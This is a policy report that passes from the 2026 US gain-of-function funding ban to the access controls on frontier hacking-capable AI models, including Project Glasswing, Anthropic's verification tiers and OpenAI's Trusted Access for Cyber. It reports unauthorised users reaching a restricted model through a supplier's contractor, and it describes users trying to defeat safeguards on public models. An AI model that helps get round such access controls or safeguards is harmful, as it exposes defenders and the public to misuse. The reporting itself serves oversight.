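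### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The order set a deadline of 2 September 2025 for a permanent policy, which the White House issued more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026.

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy closely follow the seven kinds of experiment in the 2014 policy on dual-use research of concern, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist drugs. The 2014 policy covered 15 agents and subjected qualifying work to review, whereas the 2026 policy covers any biological agent and bans federal funding for qualifying work.

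The definition of a biological agent is broad enough to include common bread mould, because it covers any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Some scientists fear they could threaten all life on Earth, while others think a ban is premature.

The ban applies only if the work could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system or trade losses from a crop disease. These consequences may also come from an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is itself dangerous. In practice, whether a project is legal to fund depends mostly on how this condition is applied.

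Under the policy, research is DGOF if it aims at one of the seven outcomes, achieves one or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, and the consequences could be serious enough. Agencies may not fund it. Research that only has the potential to achieve one of the outcomes is "potential DGOF", which agencies may fund after a review confirms that it is not DGOF. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which is clearer than P3CO's "reasonably anticipated". An experiment with a 30% chance of producing a more transmissible virus would now need at least a review. But the policy does not say how large a risk is "substantial", so it is unclear at what level of risk agencies can no longer fund an experiment.

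The policy says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote tells readers to weigh that research's contribution to vaccines and drugs against the harm. The policy also says that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products. A vaccine researcher therefore can't easily tell whether a large benefit exempts a project from the prohibition.

A separate part bars agencies from funding any life-science research in a country of concern, even if it involves no pathogen. For research in other foreign countries, the funding agency must judge whether the institution meets US safety and security standards.

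### From application to award

Consider again the microbiologist who wants to study antibiotic resistance in plague bacteria. Under the 2026 policy:

1. She decides whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF and attests to her answer in writing.
2. If it may be either, she and her university's institutional review entity write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before she applies. This committee needs at least five members with relevant scientific expertise and no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages universities to add local residents, but does not require it.
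3. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate, "under penalty of law".
4. The funding agency checks her answer. If it wants to fund the project, she and the committee produce a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.
5. A single independent board, serving all federal agencies, reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
6. If the agency funds her, the committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan.

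Unlike its 2014 predecessor, the plan is meant to change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. The policy states that the plan is not a way to permit such research safely. The microbiologist probably could not get permission to make resistant plague by offering better locks. She might instead study resistant samples that doctors had already collected from patients, or work with a strain too weak to cause serious harm.

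Bhattacharya wrote that agencies could no longer mark their own work, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story in *Science*. That is largely true of the difficult cases. P3CO's reviewers saw only what the funding agency sent them, and their names were secret. The new board must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, and it can check applications that nobody referred to it. But the board can only make recommendations, and the applicant and the agency still make the first two judgements.

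Agency heads can ask the board for an expedited review, within 30 days, if the benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds directly to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. This still requires a review, unlike the complete bypass that Nickels described officials arguing about.

The board's workload is hard to predict. NIH alone supported 200 to 300 projects a year on the 15 agents listed under the old rules, and the new policy has no list of agents. If cautious applicants declare every project they are unsure about, the board could soon miss the 90-day target.

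### Audits and penalties

Suppose a researcher wrongly attests that a project is not potential DGOF, and the funding agency misses it. Even if the board audits the full 25% of such answers that the policy allows, the chance that auditors never look at the proposal is

1 − 0.25 = 0.75

so it escapes three times in four. If auditors recognise only 80% of the bad answers they examine, the chance of catching it falls to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and it escapes four times in five.

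Random audits are much better at finding a widespread problem than an isolated mistake. If ten proposals are wrongly cleared in a year and auditors recognise every one they see, a 25% audit has about a 6% chance (0.75^10) of missing all ten. At a 5% audit rate, which the policy also allows, that chance rises to about 60%. The government could therefore learn a good deal about the honesty of the whole system from audits near the upper limit, but most individual mistakes would still get through.

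The policy otherwise relies on penalties. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science money for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance "material" to federal payments, a term from the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Even with a one-in-four chance of audit, these penalties would be a serious risk for someone tempted to lie. They do less to prevent honest errors, because a scientist who believes an experiment is harmless does not expect to be punished for it.

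Yet the policy can punish honest mistakes. The penalty for breaking the 24-hour reporting rule applies to failure to "recognize and report" unexpected DGOF research, so a researcher who never realised that a result qualified could lose funding. The policy could instead reserve the five-year exclusion for people who knew or should have known that a result qualified, and require only retraining or closer supervision after a reasonable mistake.

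### What the policy leaves out

The ban covers federal money. A university that receives any federal life-science funding must also look for privately funded dangerous gain-of-function research on its campus and report it annually, but the policy only encourages the university to stop it. Companies without federal money don't have to adopt the rules, though under the policy, not doing so may affect their future eligibility for grants and contracts. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation. The 2026 policy would not have stopped an American company from paying a private laboratory to rebuild the horsepox virus.

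Purely computational work is also outside the ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A federally funded scientist may use software to design a more transmissible virus, and the rules begin to apply when a proposal includes plans to make it. This protects the modelling that vaccine designers rely on, but it also leaves unrestricted the part of the work that is easiest to share, since anyone can email a design to a laboratory the policy does not cover. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) leads with the White House's promise of a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but monitoring imposes no duty on the scientist.

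### A ban waiting for its guidance

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) both said that the policy would take effect in mid-November 2026. The text sets a more gradual timetable, which runs from 20 July:

- by 18 October (90 days), agencies set up the review board;
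- by 17 November (120 days), agencies issue guidance to research institutions, and the government publishes its list of foreign entities of concern as appropriate;
- by 16 January 2027 (180 days), institutions create their review entities, agencies add the new terms to grants and contracts, and each agency issues guidance on how it will apply the policy itself.

The instructions to universities are therefore due in mid-November, and the committees that must follow them have until January. The *Science* story gave 26 October as the date for the board, 90 days after NIH published its notice on 28 July.

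No implementing guidance, board membership or list of entities appears to have been public by early December 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks rule changes for its researchers, had entries up to 16 November. It included NIH's guidance on a separate policy about screening DNA orders, but still listed the gain-of-function policy among future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The board may have been set up without a public announcement. If it wasn't, the first two deadlines were missed.

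The delay matters because, under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH will lift the 2025 suspension only when agencies have issued guidance and the review mechanisms exist. Until then, the 40 projects stay paused, and those that might pass the new review can't get one. The 2014 pause had the same flaw. Both times, officials made the end of the pause depend on their own paperwork, so researchers had to wait when the paperwork was late. A rule that released a project automatically if no reviewer had objected by a fixed date would shift some of the burden of delay to officials, but it would also risk releasing a dangerous project because a reviewer was slow.

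### Supporters and critics

According to Nextgov, Bhattacharya gave three principles for the policy: some categories of research are too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical field must assess and monitor its risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must answer for their reports. The U.S. Government also argues that a single standard is clearer than the "multiple, complex and subjective policies" it replaces. One policy is easier to find than four, but it is probably no less subjective, because so much depends on the terms "substantial risk" and "significant" consequences.

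Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who criticised the H5N1 experiments and is now at Stanford, has wanted tighter control for more than a decade because he thinks an accident could cause a pandemic. He gave the 2025 order cautious support, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He worries that nobody can tell how officials will apply the 2026 policy. In an extract from the *Science* story, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying that the possibilities range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Good guidance could answer this criticism, which makes the lack of it more serious.

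Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to put "a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Her main practical objection is that scientists often can't predict an experiment's outcome, which is why they do the experiment. The policy's 24-hour rule allows for surprises, but the threat of punishment for failing to recognise one strengthens her point. She also accuses the administration of treating scientists as the enemy and of betting that no serious epidemic will come during its term. Her claim about motive is harder to support than her claim about effects, because vague drafting could unintentionally discourage the same research.

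The American Society for Microbiology is concerned that broad categories will hamper the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards holding the rest of the world to US standards. In the US, he would rather the government fund safer facilities and training than prohibit research. He has also warned that severe penalties could make the consequences of doing research seem greater than its benefits to public health.

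Better facilities would reduce accidents but would not do much to stop someone else from misusing a published result. For a virus that could start a pandemic, supporters of a ban can also reply that even a very small chance of escape is too much. That argument is strongest for enhanced flu viruses and coronaviruses and weakest for TB, and a policy without a list of agents gives officials no fixed way to separate them. In an early sign of this problem, 虎嗅网 reports that NIH also halted studies of antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to fight infection, although the projects did not work directly with pathogens.

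### Did the work move elsewhere?

A funding ban could reduce risk less than the number of stopped projects implies if the same experiments continue in other countries or with private money. CSET found that researchers with US affiliations contributed to about half of the publications involving gain or loss of function from 2000 to mid-2022. The rest had no US-affiliated author, so laboratories elsewhere clearly have the skill to continue. The count does not show whether they took up work that US researchers had to drop, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of such a shift.

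The 2014 pause offers the best chance of measuring whether a pause moves research to other countries or private funders, because any displaced papers have had time to appear. A researcher could record the countries and funders of papers on the flu, SARS and MERS experiments that the pause covered, then compare the years before and after 2014. Similar experiments on viruses outside the pause would serve as a control. If the foreign or private share rose only for flu, SARS and MERS, that would be good evidence of displacement. A fall in US papers with no rise elsewhere would suggest that the pause had reduced the total. The 2025 suspension is too recent for this method, since many of the papers it prevented would not have appeared yet anyway.

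Universities must now report privately funded dangerous gain-of-function research each year, which could reveal sooner when their scientists move to private money. The reports would cover only institutions that also take federal funds, so they would miss a scientist who left a university for a company without federal grants. Agencies will also treat the information as confidential business information where appropriate.

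## Project Glasswing and restricted access to Claude Mythos

US biosecurity rules mostly apply to federally funded work, so a private company can avoid many of them. No law made Anthropic hold back its strongest hacking-capable model in April 2026. The company wrote the access rules itself, decided who met them, and planned to charge admitted users after their free credits ran out.

### What the model could do

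Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its hacking ability comes from its skill with code. According to Anthropic, in the weeks before the launch it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Besides the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, it found a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched the flaws in all three projects by the time Anthropic described them.

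The model also lowered the skill an attacker would need. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning.

In an update on 22 May, Anthropic cited several outside results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the earlier search had presumably removed some of the easier flaws, which makes the increase more impressive.

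The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The test results count against the strongest version of his claim, but Anthropic partly agrees with him. It says that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, and that they fall short on the most sophisticated flaws and on turning flaws into attacks.

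Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public because it thought no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It also expected rivals to build equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, so it restricted access to give defenders a head start. The Select Agent Program, by contrast, tries to keep plague away from attackers indefinitely. A head start is useful only if defenders fix flaws before it ends, so the best measure of Project Glasswing is how much software they patched.

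### Who got in

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 other members. They were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers Broadcom and NVIDIA, the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos.

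Members could use the model to simulate attacks on their own systems and to search for flaws in those systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. The first update came after 45 days.

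In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), is that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, and others were vendors whose code many organisations use. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were also admitted.

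Choosing members this way protects many people for each user admitted, because one vendor's patch reaches all of its customers. It does less for a hospital that runs old or custom-built software. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. With about 200 members in June, the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

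### The launch-day breach

The restriction failed on its first day, 7 April, when a small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's access at one of Anthropic's suppliers. They used it regularly for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg reported the breach on 21 April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), cites reports that three people got in, though it misdates the launch by a week.

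*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, the group's members reportedly acted out of curiosity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the supplier's systems or affected its own core systems.

The intruders seem to have done little harm, probably more because of their motives than because of Anthropic's controls. They revealed themselves by giving Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests that its own monitoring had not caught them. Someone planning an attack would not have contacted a journalist, so the number of known breaches is a minimum. The Select Agent Program's record of no reported thefts is open to the same doubt.

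David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people across the member companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approved person has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking access in a year, through carelessness or on purpose. If people leak independently, the chance of at least one leak among N people is

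1 − 0.999^N

If each person with access independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2.5% for a team of 25 and about 95% for 3,000 people. Keeping teams small helps each organisation, but a programme with thousands of users should expect leaks and plan to find them quickly.

Lindner also said that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. That is a guess. A state has more skill and patience than a few hobbyists, but the hobbyists' success doesn't show that a state tried.

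A laboratory cannot recall a stolen culture, but an AI company that discovers a breach can close the account if it keeps its model on computers it controls. If it has kept records, it can also read what the intruders asked for. The company loses this advantage if someone steals the model itself, which nobody has reported in this case.

### Defenders left waiting

Two weeks after the launch, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still had no access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA helps protect civilian government networks and essential services, and banks and power companies often look to it for advice on which threats to deal with first. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and also defends some government systems, was already using the model, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly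 evaluating it.

Critics could reasonably ask why an intelligence agency and a large bank got access before CISA, the country's main civilian cyber defender. An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, but Anthropic declined to comment on the agency's lack of access. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that both companies were working with federal agencies to get them access.

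Part of the delay seems to have come from the government. According to Defense One (2026), the Defense Secretary had ordered earlier in the year that Anthropic be declared a supply-chain risk, and President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using its products. Despite that order, the White House's national cyber director and other officials were negotiating access for civilian agencies. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, though Axios could not establish whether turmoil there had slowed its request.

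In early June a White House official said that CISA's access was "imminent" (Washington Technology, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, 2026). *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that the agency had got full access about a week before, roughly nine weeks after the launch, but still had no clear guidance from the White House. Some technology chiefs elsewhere in government complained that they had no access, and others that nobody had told them how to use the model to look for flaws.

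CISA eventually used its access to Mythos to search government code for flaws that spies or criminals could exploit, according to a July Reuters report based on three unnamed sources and cited in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the agency had started in April, it could have had about two more months to find and fix those flaws. Nobody has shown that an attacker used one of them in the meantime, so the harm from the delay is unknown.

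Defenders outside the United States also had to wait for access. All 11 outside organisations that Anthropic named at launch, including JPMorganChase, are based in the United States. According to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said at the end of May that British banks had not yet worked out access. He argued that a purely national approach could not work because banks are so interconnected. For example, a flaw in a foreign bank's payment software can hurt an American bank that has patched its own.

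Anthropic generally tells people left out that it can't safely open the model to everyone until it has better safeguards, and that it is expanding the programme as quickly as it can. This explains why access was limited but not the order in which defenders got it. Anthropic chose the launch members and has not published a ranking or scoring system that an organisation could use to challenge its place in the queue.

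### What they found, and how little they fixed

By 22 May, the first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two highest of four grades. Most members had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in the top two grades. Several members told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

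The 10,000 figure comes only from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it because members keep most of the details private. Anthropic also gave no total for how many of these flaws members had fixed. Mozilla's 271 fixes are the best public evidence, since Mozilla announced them itself. Anthropic also pointed to a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches. That is a real change in behaviour, but without a comparison group it is hard to say how much of it Mythos caused.

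More detailed figures exist for open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, so these results show what the model can do and say little about whether sharing it with selected companies worked. The process has several steps:

1. A Claude model flags a possible flaw, which becomes a candidate.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces it, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report.
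3. The project's maintainers receive the report privately and decide whether to fix the flaw.
4. Anthropic publishes the details later, normally 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch appears.

Some maintainers prefer to get candidates directly, without the outside check. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
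| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers, by either route | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

The last share makes the programme look worse than it is, because most candidates have not been reviewed and some will be wrong. A fairer figure is 12%, the share of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had patched. Even that is rough, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check.

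By May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three explanations at the time: many reports were recent, some patches appear without an announcement, and maintainers had too much work. The first explanation is weaker now, because the reports sent in May are well past the usual 90 days. But newer reports keep arriving, and the two percentages cover different mixes of severity, so they can't show whether patching has sped up or slowed down.

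Anthropic says the limit on progress used to be finding flaws and is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Skilled people must reproduce each bug, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a careful report. Many of the maintainers who receive these reports are volunteers, and they were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

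Companies fix vulnerabilities faster when the code is their own. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times the number of open-source patches that the restricted effort had recorded by November. The flaws may differ in severity, so the comparison doesn't show that the public model was more useful. But it suggests that having people available to make repairs can matter more than having the strongest model.

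Candidate vulnerabilities kept accumulating faster than patches in the autumn. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 26,153 candidates and 421 patches on Anthropic's dashboard in about early September. By 2 November the totals had risen by 11,813 candidates and 208 patches, or about 57 new candidates per additional patch.

The backlog is itself a risk because a list of thousands of unpatched flaws is valuable to an attacker. Anthropic and its six review firms must protect it much as a laboratory protects a freezer of pathogens. Unlike a pathogen, a flaw on the list stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the patch. Delay also wastes effort. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

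### Can outsiders trust the counts?

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, and has followed Glasswing since its launch. He compared Anthropic's dashboard with its ledger, a public list with a hash for each flaw Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic had also updated the ledger only twice, in large batches. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile it and that people had not checked it closely enough.

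He also found that Claude rated flaws as more serious than maintainers did. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades and maintainers put 51.3%. Maintainers' ratings exist only for some flaws, usually those with a published advisory, so this sample may not be typical. The outside firms had found a smaller gap in May, when they confirmed 62.4% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had placed in those grades.

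If the members' count of 10,000 flaws relies on the model's own ratings, and those ratings were as inflated as the firms found them to be in open-source code, about 6,200 of the flaws would still be high or critical. If members rated the flaws themselves, the count needs no such reduction. Either number is large, so the doubt is more about how many serious flaws members found than whether they found any.

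The share of findings confirmed as real, 94.2% in November, also needs careful interpretation because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic also asks the firms to review serious findings first, so the untested candidates may be less reliable. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer tool curl, found that only one of the five vulnerabilities Mythos reported in his software was real, according to Garrity. Five reports on one project are too few to contradict thousands of reviews, but they show that a single maintainer's results can differ greatly from the overall rate.

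In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, because many were duplicates. The correction supports some of Garrity's doubts about the records, but it also shows that the company is willing to lower its own numbers.

Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while it withheld the details. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Anthropic's hashes of the withheld details partly address the objection, since outsiders can check the details against them once Anthropic publishes a flaw. However, a hash cannot show that a finding was accurate or serious, and Anthropic could leave a finding off the list. An independent auditor with access to the unpublished findings could check a random sample without making them public.

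### Results without the model

In August Anthropic began offering output-only access, in which customers receive the model's results but cannot instruct it. By then Mythos 5 had replaced Mythos Preview, and the US government had lifted an order that suspended it in June. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. Someone who only receives a patch has far less opportunity to do so.

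The first such service was Claude Security, for business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans. A user selects a collection of the company's code, and Mythos 5 scans it and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve every patch. The user can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Interactive work on a patch uses other models that the company already has access to. Anthropic also began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products on the same principle.

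This resembles how US officials wanted to handle the H5N1 papers, by sharing the useful conclusions while limiting access to the dangerous methods. That is easier here because each customer mainly needs results about its own code.

Output-only access has two weaknesses. First, a list of flaws in someone else's program would help an attacker even without an exploit, so the protection depends on how well Anthropic ensures that customers scan only code they own. Open-source code makes this harder because anyone may lawfully copy it. Second, a patch reveals something about the flaw it corrects, which puts people who are slow to install it at risk. This is true of every security patch, and leaving the flaw unfixed would usually be worse.

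Even so, output-only access is probably the best trade-off in Anthropic's design. It reaches companies that might never pass the checks for direct access, and it gives a dishonest customer much less to misuse. Anthropic has not published the figures that would test this judgement, namely how many customers use it and how many flaws they have fixed.

Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security at the same time. The fund is for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating repairs in ways others can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. This shifts spending towards the bottleneck, although the credits cover model use and do not pay volunteers to review patches.

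### The Cyber Verification Program

Glasswing began as a list of organisations that Anthropic had picked. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for access, to cover Mythos models. The programme had previously loosened safeguards only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Glasswing members moved into its top tier without needing fresh approval for current models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described three tiers in December:

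| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

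Organisations must show that they are real businesses, and individuals must prove their identity. An established testing firm applying for Red Team Access also needs evidence of its record, such as an industry accreditation or credit for a publicly listed vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence can submit several other documents instead, including proof that at least two of its testers hold recognised qualifications. All tiers prohibit extortion, election interference, physical damage and mass destruction of data, even for approved users.

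Higher access tiers have stricter security requirements. Defense Access requires more than a password to log in, and from 15 December the login method must also resist phishing. For Red Team Access, organisations must also use devices they control, limit outgoing network connections and run background checks on staff. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on and devices with malware protection.

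Anthropic enforces some of these requirements automatically. On its developer platform, access stays off until a customer's settings meet the rules. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in the two higher tiers, all its teams lose access until it is back within the limit. For other requirements, such as background checks, the applicant only states that it complies. The Select Agent Program inspects a laboratory before certifying it and has the FBI check each person. Anthropic's method is far quicker, but an organisation that exaggerates its controls could gain access.

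Anthropic makes most of the decisions alone and may withdraw access at its sole discretion. It reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large projects of this kind, but in December it was still both selling access and deciding who qualified. CDC and APHIS have a similar conflict of interest when they regulate laboratories they own, although Anthropic's conflict also involves revenue.

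An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives general reasons for refusing applicants, including work that is not mainly defensive, an identity Anthropic can't confirm, and a risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might use the capabilities for other purposes. The NSA's early access shows that this caution is not a ban. Applicants can see from these reasons what the company considers, but Anthropic keeps a great deal of discretion in each case.

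Rules for serving clients are stricter. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model on a customer's behalf, and its staff must review the results before the customer sees them. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications for defensive products whose users can't instruct the model, which it had not accepted in October. Products that let customers prompt the model directly were still unavailable.

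Vetting before access does little about an approved employee who later misuses the model. Anthropic relies on monitoring for that, and by default it requires users of Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days. But some customers have an exemption under which Anthropic stores none of their data, and for now they can keep this exemption in the verification programme. They may have good reasons for it, such as protecting medical records, but investigators would have little to examine if an employee of an exempt customer misused the model. Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor data held on the customer's own computers.

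### How Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2

In December 2026 Mythos 5.2 was available to vetted cyber defenders and, through a separate programme, to life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% below those of Mythos Preview. Organisations that passed the checks but could not afford the original model can now buy about three times as many tokens with the same money.

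The restriction has also changed. Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use, are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help with dangerous tasks. In April, outsiders had to get past the access controls to use the model at all, but now they can reach it through an ordinary account and try to defeat the safeguards. Public safety therefore depends less on limiting who has access and more on how well the safeguards work.

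On 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other AI company had developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. By the end of that month it had released Fable 5, the first public version of a Mythos-class model. The safeguards may have improved enough in those weeks, but Anthropic, which wanted to sell the model, made that judgment itself.

Public models have also caught up with older restricted ones. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Ordinary customers can buy Opus 5.5, but the safeguards keep them from using all of that ability unless Anthropic has approved them for the verification programme.

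## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and customer screening

OpenAI began taking applications for Trusted Access for Cyber two months before Anthropic started Project Glasswing with organisations it had selected. People and organisations prove who they are, and those OpenAI approves get models that refuse less of their security work.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the reasoning with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might send before fixing a program or an attacker before breaking into one. A classifier that reads only the request has to block both or help both, so OpenAI decided to look at who was asking.

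### Four cyber models in seven months

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and able to look for flaws in a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up, mostly banks and security firms. Five of them, including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, were also launch members of Glasswing.

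GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. At first it was more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that an updated version in June scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

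In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had extra training in finding unknown flaws and building exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two flaws that the model found in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could have combined them, and OpenAI reported them to Google. In a test of finding and writing up flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model it was built on. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

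The fourth model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale of dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026). In an early project on Firefox, it found 81 unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity. But GPT-6 Astra, the general model it came from, has the same rating, and the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. Approval therefore gives customers permission more than extra ability. As with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, public safety depends heavily on the safeguards on the model that everyone can use.

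### What OpenAI checks

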